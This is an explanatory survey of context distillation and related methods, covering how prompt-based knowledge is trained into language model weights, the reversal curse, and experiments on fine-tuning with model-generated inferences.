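# Which in-context learning behaviours survive distillation into a language model's weights

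## What does it mean to distil a context into a model's weights?

Context distillation trains a language model "to reproduce, without the context, the outputs it would have produced with it" (*Encode Once, Answer Many*, 2026). The context is text placed before the model's input, such as a document, a list of rules, a set of worked examples or the description of a persona.

A model with a document in its prompt can repeat what the document states, draw conclusions that it leaves unstated, follow its instructions and copy the pattern of its examples. Distillation may preserve only some of these abilities, so experiments are needed to find out which ones the trained model reproduces.

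### Prompts, weights and two ways of learning

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and predicts again. The model's weights, millions or billions of numbers, determine its predictions. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next in some text slightly more probable.

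The prompt is whatever text the model receives before it starts to write. It changes the predictions and leaves the weights alone. Suppose the prompt contains this invented note:

> Every lighthouse on the Corran coast is red. Skerry Point is a lighthouse on the Corran coast.

If a prompt says that Skerry Point is red, a capable model answers "red" when asked for its colour, even though its training data never mentioned the place. This is in-context learning: the model uses facts, instructions or examples in the prompt, and its weights don't change. The effect lasts only while that material is in the prompt. Processing the material also takes computation on every use, sometimes a lot. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) notes that instructions and written-out reasoning are sometimes more than ten times as long as the task itself.

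Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights, so the effect lasts. In the simplest version, ordinary fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict the next token of the source text. The model often knows a document less well after this training than after reading it once in the prompt. Context distillation is one attempt to combine the permanence of fine-tuning with the flexibility of the prompt.

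### The procedure

Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, set out the standard recipe for a document. With the lighthouse note it runs as follows.

1. Choose a context, *c*. Here it is the two-sentence note.
2. Collect questions, *x*. Usually a language model writes them from the context: "Is Skerry Point red?", "What should a sailor look for at Skerry Point?"
3. Let the teacher answer. The teacher is the model with *c* in its prompt. The developers keep its answer, *y*, and in many versions also the probabilities that it gave to the other possible tokens at each step.
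4. Train the student. The student is a copy of the model that receives *x* alone. An algorithm adjusts its weights until its predictions along *y* come close to the teacher's.

After that, the student answers new questions without the note. In older forms of knowledge distillation, a small network typically imitates a larger one. Here, as Snell and colleagues stress, the teacher and student start out identical, and only the difference in their inputs drives the training. They can share one network. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a frozen model. The model acts as the teacher when the adapter is off and as the student when it is on.

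Training on a single question risks overfitting, so Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, use the word "internalization" only for training on many varied questions about the same context, which aims to let the student handle questions it has not seen. The context should also change the answers to the training questions. If it has no bearing on a question, the teacher and student already agree, and the student has nothing to learn from it. Kujanpää and colleagues regard these irrelevant questions as harmless but wasteful.

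### The loss, and one token by hand

Training needs a number for how far the student still is from the teacher. That number is the loss. Write p(y | c, x) for the probability that the teacher, with the context, gives to an answer, and q(y | x) for the probability that the student gives to the same answer without it. The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y} p(y\mid c,x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

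The training program averages this over the questions. It cannot sum over every possible answer, so it compares the two next-token distributions at each position in one answer and takes the mean.

Forward KL weights each gap in log-probability by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student heavily for giving low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), weights the gaps by the student's probabilities, so it penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Both are zero only when the two distributions agree.

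Take the first token of the answer to "Is Skerry Point red?" The teacher has read the note and puts 0.9 on "yes". The student has not, and puts 0.2 on it. Treat every other token as a single alternative, with 0.1 from the teacher and 0.8 from the student. Then

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.354-0.208\approx 1.15\ \text{nats},$$

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Reverse KL on the same numbers comes to about 1.36. If training lifts the student's "yes" to 0.6, the forward KL falls to about 0.23, and at 0.9 it is zero.

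Lumping tokens together is a simplification, but developers do something similar because storing a full distribution over tens of thousands of tokens takes a lot of memory. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) stored the teacher's fifty most likely tokens at each position and grouped all the others into a fifty-first category. Snell and colleagues sampled a hundred tokens from the teacher and used their frequencies instead of the full distribution.

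The loss also measures how much reading the context could still improve the student's next-token predictions, as Kujanpää and colleagues explain. If a student had zero loss on every possible question, having the context available would not improve its predictions.

### Who writes the training text

In off-policy training, the program compares the two models on answers the teacher writes. In on-policy training, the student writes the answers without the context, and the teacher, with the context, computes its own probabilities for each next token of the student's text. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers both with a single formula, changing only which model writes the answers.

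The usual complaint against off-policy training is exposure bias. The student trains on text by a better-informed writer, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. For this reason, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trained on student-written text with reverse KL. Student-written text is usually paired with reverse KL and teacher-written text with forward KL, but Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, treat the writer and the direction of the KL as separate choices and also test the other two combinations. The direction matters, as Tang and Yang (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, where reverse KL passed on a reasoning skill but few new facts.

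### Where the method came from

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "context distillation" in December 2021. They wanted a model to behave as if it had been given a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, without having to include that long prompt. They trained it on equal parts ordinary pretraining data and questions from the website Stack Exchange. Six months later, Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) published a similar method in *Prompt Injection*, which they believed was the first in which teacher and student receive different inputs. (Their title has since become the name of an attack that hides hostile instructions in a model's input.) For prompts that came without data, they trained a second model to generate plausible inputs. Snell and colleagues then extended the idea from fixed prompts to instructions, explanations,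 worked examples and the teacher's own step-by-step reasoning. This early work mostly taught models a manner or a task. Kujanpää and colleagues applied the method to new facts in free-form documents, where it becomes important to know whether the student can make deductions from what it has learned.

### Three kinds of training that are easy to confuse

A claim that someone "trained a model on a document" can refer to quite different procedures.

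Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the source text itself, which has a different effect from putting that text in the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next with great confidence. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes very good at counting, but does not predict 64 as the first number when its prompt is empty. Fine-tuning makes the model predict more text like the source, whereas prompting makes it predict what would come after the source. A model fine-tuned on the lighthouse note would therefore readily produce sentences about red lighthouses on the Corran coast, while a model prompted with the note would answer like someone who has just read about them.

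Augmentation adds to the training data text that a model has written from the source. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversed statements and inferences that link one document to others, and then fine-tuned on the augmented data. For the note, this might add the sentence "Skerry Point is red". Next-token training then runs as before, but the data now states the implications of the source that the model wrote down, and omits any it missed.

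Distillation on the teacher's full next-token distribution also uses the probabilities of tokens that the teacher could have written but didn't. In the worked example, this helps once the student has reached the right value, 0.9 on "yes". A loss that compares the distributions then produces no further change, while training on sampled answers keeps moving the student. Nine times in ten the sample is "yes" and pushes the student's probability a little above 0.9, and one time in ten it is something else and pushes the probability down about nine times as hard. These pushes cancel only on average. Snell and colleagues call the resulting updates noisy, and Kujanpää and colleagues argue that the noise increases the number of examples needed and makes the model forget more of what it had learned.

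There is no clear line between the last two. Yan and colleagues list two common losses for context distillation, one that trains on tokens sampled from the teacher and one that trains on the teacher's full distribution, and they use the first. With enough samples, both train the model toward the same target. So a report that "distillation" beat "fine-tuning" means little unless we know what text each model trained on and whether it received tokens or probabilities.

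### Deductions and instructions

Deductive inference means reaching a conclusion that follows from supplied facts but is not stated in them. For example, concluding that "Skerry Point is red" requires combining both sentences of the note.

Instructional inference means using a stated rule or description to work out how to act on a new input, and then acting that way. Suppose a library tells its chatbot to "write every sum of money in words, never in digits." A borrower asks what she owes for a book five days late at twenty pence a day. The right reply is "One pound". A model that can recite the rule perfectly but still writes "£1.00" knows the rule without following it. This gap doesn't arise in deduction, because the task there is to state the conclusion.

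Papers draw this line in different places. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) classes instruction following as deductive reasoning, and uses "instruction inference" to mean guessing an unstated instruction from examples. The broader usage is defensible, since applying a rule to an instance is a kind of deduction, but it is useful to distinguish the two abilities because they need different tests and a training method may preserve one and damage the other.

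### The retained share

To say how much survived, one needs three scores on the same test: the untrained model without the context, the teacher with it (an open-book test), and the student without it (closed-book). The retained share is the student's gain over the untrained model divided by the gain that the context gives the teacher. If the untrained model answers 20% of the questions correctly, the teacher 80% and the student 65%, then

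$$\frac{65-20}{80-20}=\frac{45}{60}=75\%.$$

Choi and colleagues introduced this measure as the "PI score" and set it to zero whenever the student scores below the untrained model. They used it only where the prompt improves the task score, since otherwise there is no improvement to retain.

The retained share becomes unstable when the context helps only a little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Choi and colleagues' model scored 64.2 without its prompt and 67.9 with it, a gap of 3.7 points. A student that scores 64.5 has a retained share of 8%, and one that scores 68.2 has a share of 108%. Each point of accuracy changes the share by 27 percentage points here, compared with less than 2 in the invented example.

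The retained share can exceed 100% even when the gap between the scores with and without the prompt is not small. Ye and colleagues distilled a prompt for medical questions into a small Llama model that scored 59.4 without the prompt and 66.4 with it. The student scored 76.3, a retained share of about 240%. The prompt cannot account for all of that gain, and a good part probably came from practice on the training questions. Ye and colleagues give this explanation for similar results in mathematics and games.

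Hao and colleagues ran on-policy context distillation for competition mathematics and gave the teacher wrong solutions, or solutions to other problems, instead of the correct ones. The students still improved substantially. An instruction to reason briefly, on its own, raised mean accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 10.6 for the correct solutions. A student's gain is therefore weak evidence that it absorbed the content of the context, unless a second student, trained in the same way on an irrelevant context, gains much less. This is less of a concern for tests on invented facts, because a model is unlikely to learn those by reasoning more briefly.

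An average can also hide which items were lost. Suppose the student that scored 65% took a test of 100 questions, half about stated facts and half about deductions from them, on which the untrained model got 10 right in each half and the teacher got 40. If the student got 40 of the stated facts and 25 of the deductions, it retained all of the teacher's gain on stated facts but only half of the gain on deductions. The overall figure would still be 75%. Separate scores for each kind of question would show this difference, and comparing answers one by one can reveal differences that those scores miss. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found, mainly in image classifiers, that students often disagreed with their teachers on many individual cases even when they were at least as accurate.

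## What can a model deduce from facts in its prompt but not from facts it was trained on?

A language model can usually reverse a fact in its prompt (infer "B is A" from "A is B") or combine it with a second fact. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, the model often fails at both, even when it can repeat the sentences. Context distillation aims to close this gap. The gap's size varies by deduction, and in one case it hardly exists because the model also does badly with the facts in its prompt.

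### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Every training sentence put the name before the description for thirty of these celebrities, and the description first for another thirty. The last thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases in each order used, which made 3,600 documents. They then asked the model about the first two groups in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training data. In a separate test, they put the fact in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the share of exactly correct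 answers was as follows.

| Order in the source sentence | Fine-tuned, asked in the same order | Fine-tuned, asked in reverse | Fact in the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50% is partly an effect of strict marking, since a model is more likely to reproduce a name exactly than a whole description.

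Training might have raised the probability of the right name without making it the most likely one, in which case a model could score zero despite having learned something. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen one in twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes, and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the random names. The comparisons gave no evidence that training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" had taught the model anything about whom to name when asked for the director.

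Accuracy in the reverse direction stayed close to zero even after the researchers varied the training settings, switched to a Llama model, and enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents for the smallest GPT-3. Order also mattered in instructions. Llama models trained on instructions that gave a question first and its answer second answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. Models trained on instructions that gave the answer first ("answer with this when you see that") got fewer than 7% right.

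With the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 models of all four sizes scored between 96.67% and 100%, so these models can infer "B is A" from "A is B". The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite fair, because the prompt held the one relevant fact and three solved examples of the task, while the fine-tuned model had to find the right fact among ninety.

The best-known evidence for the reversal curse is also the weakest. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for a child, it was right only 33% of the time, with ten attempts at each question. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data. The model may also have declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it to protect people's privacy.

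### The same facts in the prompt and in the training data

Lampinen and colleagues made the fairer comparison, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned the model on a dataset and separately gave the original model the same dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeat one another and the model did worse with very long prompts. This could leave out a fact needed to answer a question, so if anything it puts the prompted model at a disadvantage.

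In the first test, on the fictional celebrities, Gemini reversed almost all of the facts when its prompt contained the entire dataset, but the fine-tuned model's accuracy was near zero. So prompting works even when the prompt contains more than the one relevant sentence.

The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four candidate names in each question. It always favoured names that it had learned to produce after a description, whereas the names in the test had only appeared at the start of a sentence. Part of the collapse may therefore reflect a habit about which names can end a sentence, and would be weak evidence about the model's ability to deduce.

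The researchers then built datasets of their own, with these kinds of item:

| Dataset and inference | What the model sees | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense reversals | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? |
| Syllogisms | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Which of six statements relates troff and yomp? ("All troff are yomp") |
| Hierarchy, reversal | gruds are a type of abmes | abmes include gruds |
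| Hierarchy, syllogism | gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | gruds are rony |
| Hierarchy, held-out category | only which larger category something belongs to | everything that follows from that |

The first dataset has a hundred comparisons, each repeated in ten training examples with different opening phrases. The second has 69 training examples. Its six test statements combine "all", "some" and "no" with the two possible directions. The hierarchy covers 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, spread over 2,200 short encyclopaedia-style documents. Its test also includes rephrased versions of the trained facts, to check that the model has learned the material at all.

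Lampinen and colleagues used invented words because a model that already knows about dogs and mammals could answer from its earlier training. Their hierarchy copies real categories to keep the uneven structure of real knowledge, but replaces every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense term: "gruds" are dogs, "abmes" are mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded. Gemini scored near chance on the nonsense reversals and the syllogisms when it had not seen the material, which confirms that the answers cannot be guessed from the wording.

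However, Gemini became much worse at reversing the facts from its prompt when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. They suspect that a model makes poorer use of a long prompt full of meaningless words. If so, tests that use nonsense words understate how much prompting helps with ordinary text.

For these datasets, the researchers compute the probability that the model gives to each candidate completion, rather than having it write an answer, and count the question as correct if the true completion has the highest probability. If the correct word after "gruds are" is "rony", a model that gives "rony" a probability of 0.02 and "zept" a probability of 0.01 passes, although it would hardly ever write either word. The wrong candidates are hard to rule out because they are properties that other categories in the dataset have, as "zept" is. This scoring is lenient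 because the model only has to rank the right answer first, but it is also strict because the model can't work through the problem in writing beforehand.

### Which inferences the prompt helped with

On the nonsense reversals, putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a much smaller margin than on the celebrity reversals. The model's difficulty with invented words in long prompts may explain this.

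The fine-tuned model scored above chance on the syllogisms, and the prompted model scored much higher still. A fine-tuned model can get some syllogisms right without any logic. Training on text that often puts X near Y and Y near Z makes a model more likely to put X and Z in one sentence, which happens to give the valid conclusion for "All X are Y, all Y are Z". This shortcut fails for most other forms. For example, if some sailors are poets and some poets are bankrupt, it doesn't follow that any sailor is bankrupt. An above-chance score on syllogisms is therefore poor evidence of deduction unless the test includes forms where association leads to the wrong answer.

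In the hierarchy, facts in the prompt had an overall advantage over facts in the training data. The advantage was slight for rephrased facts, considerably larger for reversals and syllogisms, and almost absent for held-out categories. For a held-out category, the training documents might state only that a breed is a kind of dog, and the model has to infer the breed's other properties. Gemini did poorly on this even with the documents in its prompt. Distillation can't be expected to help much here, because the teacher would give the student few correct inferences to learn from.

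The hierarchy also produced an exception to the reversal curse, because with fine-tuning alone the model reversed some of its facts at a rate above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model can infer these reversals from other facts in the data. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse that statement directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can guess that an eagle is a bird.

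A later experiment supports this explanation. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained new models from scratch on a larger hierarchy of 1,100 entities and tested them in two ways. In the first test, models could use such associations to find the answer. In the second, the right and wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy and shared most of their features, so knowing that eagles have wings didn't help because the other options had wings too. The models reversed facts fairly well in the first test and did worse in the second. This makes it likely that much of Gemini's success with reversals in the hierarchy was also association, although the experiment did not use fine-tuned Gemini models.

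Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues also tested whether the failures happen because something is missing. They trained a model on 20,000 facts about a thousand entities, along with the reversals of all but 200 of those facts. The model could recall the facts in the order it had learned them, and it could reverse a fact that was in its prompt. But without the fact in its prompt, it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right, even though it had trained on 19,800 others.

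Another of their tests used codebooks, tables that assign a code to each of forty symbols. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the table but never in the encoded messages the model saw in training. The model could recite the table, and could encode those symbols when the table was in its prompt, but it scored close to zero without the table there. It had learned both the table and how to encode, but could not use the two together for those symbols unless the table was in its prompt.

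### An invented procedure

Facts are only part of what people put in prompts. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a procedure, a made-up relative of the derivative from calculus that they called a "derivatoid". Each type of function has its own rule. An exponential $b^x$ becomes $x^b$, for instance, and sin becomes "meep". The derivatoid of a product $u \cdot v$ is $v \cdot u$ plus the product of the two separate derivatoids. So

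$$35^{x}\cdot\sin(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\sin(x)\cdot 35^{x}+x^{35}\cdot\mathrm{meep}(x).$$

The model is not given these rules. It has to work out how to transform a new expression from a few worked examples, which appear either in the prompt or in its training data. Some combinations appear only in the test. The examples might multiply exponentials by polynomials, and logarithms by trigonometric functions, while the test expression multiplies an exponential by a logarithm.

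With few examples, prompting usually did better than fine-tuning. Adding examples to the prompt changed little, while fine-tuning improved steadily as its training set grew. Both methods handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones, which surprised the researchers. For this procedure, fine-tuning mainly seems to need more examples than prompting does. By contrast, a dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help at all with the reversal curse.

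The scores may overstate what the model learned. They measure how much of the correct output the model's answer reproduced in the right order, so a partly correct answer earned partial credit. The first half of the correct output is the two factors of the input in swapped order, and a model could earn a fair amount of credit by copying them in that order without learning that $35^x$ turns into $x^{35}$.

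In a follow-up with eight training examples, the researchers added a remark identifying the two types of function to each training answer. This improved the results only when the remark came before the answer. The benefit probably came from the model writing such a remark during the test before giving its answer.

### Newer models and ordinary words

The gap also appears without nonsense words, which, like candidate rankings, are far from normal use and might have caused it. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) used 75 invented but plausible news items in ordinary language, each with five multiple-choice questions. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered well with the news in the prompt and poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on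 it.

Part of this gap appears on questions that require no deduction. Another item reports that a runner, Andres Patel, has just become the fastest man over 100 metres, and the question is who holds that title. The news states the answer outright, but the question reverses the order by giving the title and asking for the name.

The two smallest Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, struggled even with the news in their prompts. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on some of the hierarchy's tests, including syllogisms, with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The advantage of prompting depends on how well the model reasons from its prompt, so a weak model would be a poor teacher for a student distilled from it.

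*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) repeated the comparison on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and had the model write its answers. Because the model had never learned to produce some celebrities' names, the training data also included requests for a random name from the list, which gave it practice writing every one. The fine-tuned model still could not go from description to name, even with sixteen attempts per question, so a lack of practice writing the names doesn't fully explain the reversal curse. Prompting again gave the best results on these reversals. Further training in recalling facts step by step before answering raised performance on syllogisms in a simplified hierarchy to roughly the level of prompting, but performance on reversals remained well below that level.

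Google's smaller open model Gemma-3 4B fails in the same way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned it on the nonsense comparisons, the celebrities and the hierarchy, with many of the facts stated in both directions. For facts it had seen in only one direction, its accuracy in the other was near 0%, even on the hierarchy, where Gemini 1.5 Flash had got some reversals right. The scoring may explain the difference, since Gemma had to produce the right word, while Gemini only had to rank it above a few wrong ones.

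In other experiments, models show some ability to deduce from trained facts, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion from its training data, with neither the premises nor any reasoning steps in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on simple relations such as "equal to" and "less than". A model might learn in training that a < b and b < c, and then have to judge whether a < c. The training changed only the new symbols' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The models mostly beat chance by a statistically significant margin, both on these chains and on symmetry (if a = b, then b = a), but they did not reason consistently. The contrast with the celebrity results suggests that the near-total failure on celebrities depends partly on what the model learns and how it is tested.

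Sometimes a model fails to produce a trained fact even when no deduction is needed. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained small models on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" and then asked for the capital in different words. Pythia-410M got 2.4% right and Qwen2.5-1.5B 48.2%. The researchers then repeated the training on the same sentences, but while the model learned each fact, they shifted its internal state towards the one that a request such as "Capital of X:" produces. Accuracy rose to 94.3% and 99.3%, even though the test wording was not used in training or in computing the shift.

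A wrong answer to a deductive question can therefore mean the model never retrieved the premise. Lampinen and colleagues' rephrased facts partly guard against this, and any test of a distilled student needs a similar check. Distillation may also make premises easier to retrieve, separate from any effect on deduction, because its training data consists of many differently worded questions about the same source.

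## Does training on the model's own written inferences close the gap?

A model that can reverse a fact in its prompt can also write out the reversal, and developers can add that sentence to the training data. Training on such inferences raises scores on many deductions that models fail after ordinary fine-tuning, sometimes above what the same model scores with the source in its prompt. The gain is hard to interpret, though, because the added sentences may include the test answers.

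### One fact through the whole procedure

Suppose one document about the invented Corran coast contains the sentence "Skerry Point is taller than Gannet Rock" and another contains "Gannet Rock is taller than Hob Ness".

1. The model reads the first sentence alone. It writes a paraphrase, "Skerry Point has a greater height than Gannet Rock", and a reversal, "Gannet Rock is shorter than Skerry Point".
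2. The model reads both documents together and writes an implication that neither of them states: "Skerry Point is taller than Hob Ness".
3. The developers fine-tune the model on the two source sentences and the three new ones, using next-token training.
4. They test the model closed-book. Is Gannet Rock taller or shorter than Skerry Point? Which is taller, Skerry Point or Hob Ness?

A model trained only on the source would have to deduce the answer to each question. After step 3, the model only has to recall a sentence from its training data, because it made the deduction earlier, while the source was in the prompt. If it had mistakenly written that Skerry Point is the tallest lighthouse on the coast, it would have learned that too.

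### Rephrasing each sentence and linking the documents

Lampinen and colleagues call the first step local augmentation and the second global augmentation. Their local prompt included solved examples, one of which rewords "trillips are taller than zax" as "zax are shorter than trillips" and in two other ways. For global augmentation, they put the entire training set in the prompt, added one target document at the end, and asked for all the consequences of that document given the others.

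Fine-tuning on the augmented data did about as well on the celebrity reversals as prompting, which was almost perfect, while ordinary fine-tuning scored near zero. It beat prompting on the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy's tests. It even improved accuracy on rephrased facts, which need no deduction. The held-out categories remained hard, as they had been even for the prompted model.

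A model can do better after training on its own inferences than with the source in its prompt. One reason is that the prompted model had to answer without written reasoning, whereas during augmentation it had written at length about every document. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning makes the nonsense words familiar, which may account for part of the advantage over prompting.

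The layout of the training data also mattered. Splitting augmented documents into single sentences and training on each separately consistently improved results, but splitting documents without augmentation sometimes made results worse. The researchers' explanation is that a paraphrase is easy to predict when it comes right after the original sentence, so the loss is small and training barely changes the weights.

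Augmentation was less successful with the invented "derivatoid" procedure. Remarks generated by a computer program improved results, but similar remarks written by a language model did not. However, the researchers had not tuned the prompt they used to get those remarks from the model.

### Checking the inferences before training

A year earlier, *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek et al., 2024) had added a safeguard against false inferences. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Given a seed statement, the model (Llama-2-7B) writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it, and estimates the probability that each is true. A program then looks for the most probable way to label the statements true or false without inconsistency. If the seed is true, its implications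 must be true and the statements that contradict it must be false, but if the seed is false, the others can be either.

Take the seed "ravens are mammals", and suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.1 to the implication "ravens produce milk" and 0.9 to the contradiction "ravens lay eggs". The best combinations with a true and with a false seed are

$$0.6\times0.1\times0.1=0.006 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\times0.9\times0.9=0.324.$$

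The program therefore rejects the seed, although the model thought it more likely true than not, and keeps "ravens lay eggs" for fine-tuning.

On CREAK, a test of true and false claims about people and things, this procedure raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% using only seeds the model wrote itself. Without the consistency step, accuracy was 77.5%. The claims mostly concern things the model may already know, so the result is evidence that the procedure makes existing knowledge more coherent, but it is little evidence about whether the procedure helps a model absorb a new document.

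For new facts, Akyürek and colleagues treat the seed fact as true, and the consistency step only discards generated statements that conflict with it. They tested this on MQUAKE, where a model learns counterfactual facts and then answers questions that combine them with other facts. For example, changing the prime minister also changes who the prime minister's spouse is. With ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.0% after training on implications. Accuracy rose to 41.7% when the model first recalled related facts and then combined them with the new one, which puts two-hop inferences directly into the training data. With a thousand new facts, fine-tuning scored 4.1% and the best version of the method scored 15.4%. An early form of context distillation, which trains on the model's continuations of the new fact, scored 4.4% with ten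 facts and 3.3% with a thousand.

The method also helped with reversals, though unevenly. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Order in the training sentence | Fine-tuning, same order | Fine-tuning, reversed | Deductive closure, same order | Deductive closure, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 95.3 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 48.3 |
| Person, then description | 83.7 | 3.7 | 81.3 | 10.7 |
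| Description, then person | 99.7 | 3.0 | 99.7 | 15.7 |

The early form of context distillation (second row) did better on reversals, at 27.0%, but its accuracy in the trained order fell to 54.3%.

These reversal scores are far below the near-perfect result that Lampinen and colleagues got with augmentation. Part of the difference comes from the test, since Llama had to write the exact answer while Gemini only had to rank four names. The prompts also differed. Lampinen and colleagues gave their model worked examples of reversal, whereas Akyürek and colleagues reused their general prompt from CREAK. They chose not to tailor it to this benchmark because a tailored version "could trivially re-generate all the test examples".

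### Paraphrases, implications or questions?

Park and colleagues compared three ways of generating training text from their invented news items. In the first, a Qwen 2.5 model paraphrased the item repeatedly. In the second, it wrote paragraphs about what the item implied. In the third, Self-QA, the model wrote questions about the news in one conversation. In another, with the news in its prompt, it answered them step by step as if it had always known the facts. Each method produced 1,024 training conversations per news item, and the prompts used in training did not include the news.

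Self-QA did best across model sizes and subject areas. In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained this way scored almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt. The gains were smaller for scientific and historical discoveries, for records such as the fastest runner, and for world events. All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions.

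The generated text suggests why questions worked better. One item defines the "sumgit transform" of a function f as

$$g(n)=\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(k)\Big).$$

The sample paraphrase restates the formula. The sample implication is praise for the transform's uses in signal processing, finance and epidemiology, and contains no calculation. One of the generated questions is about the case where g is constant, and its answer shows that f must then be zero after the first term. Self-QA thus gave the model practice in using the definition. It also gave practice in answering questions, which the test required, so some of its advantage may come from the format.

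The success in mathematics and coding probably has two causes. First, a question about "addiplication" contains the word that the news defined, which makes the definition easy to retrieve. By contrast, "Are we alone in the universe?" doesn't mention Ming Zhou, the astrophysicist who detects an alien signal in another news item, and the model already has a well-practised answer to it. Second, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. A model that has memorised the definition of addiplication can write it down and then substitute the numbers, much as if the formula were in the prompt. The models could therefore score highly in these subjects after learning only to recall a rule when its name comes up.

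Park and colleagues also found that the benefit disappeared almost entirely when the news item came before the generated text in a training example. This held for all three kinds of text and at every model size. They call the effect contextual shadowing. Their explanation, similar to the one Lampinen and colleagues give for the effect of splitting documents, is that the model can easily predict the answer when the news item is in context, so it learns little from it. A textbook that defines a term and then applies it may be poor training material for the same reason.

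At some point during fine-tuning, the models in most runs also became worse at answering questions with the news in the prompt, though longer training often restored this ability.

### Training the model to write better inferences

The methods described so far depend on a prompt that a person wrote. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to improve the generated text. In their system, SEAL, a Qwen2.5-7B model lists the implications of a passage from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. The model writes five lists for each of fifty passages. The researchers train three separate copies of the model on each list, then test the copies on the questions without showing them the passage. They then fine-tune the original model to write lists like the best one for each passage. One round takes 750 small training runs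 and about six hours on two high-end processors.

The untrained model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage, and fine-tuning on a single passage raised this to only 33.5%. Adding the model's own implications to the training text raised accuracy to 39.7%, while adding implications from the much stronger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of SEAL, training with the small model's own implications raised accuracy to 47.0%. When one model had to learn 200 passages together, SEAL scored 43.8%, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4.1's implications.

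A comparison of prompts makes the achievement look smaller. These are the closed-book scores for single passages:

| Instruction to the model | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
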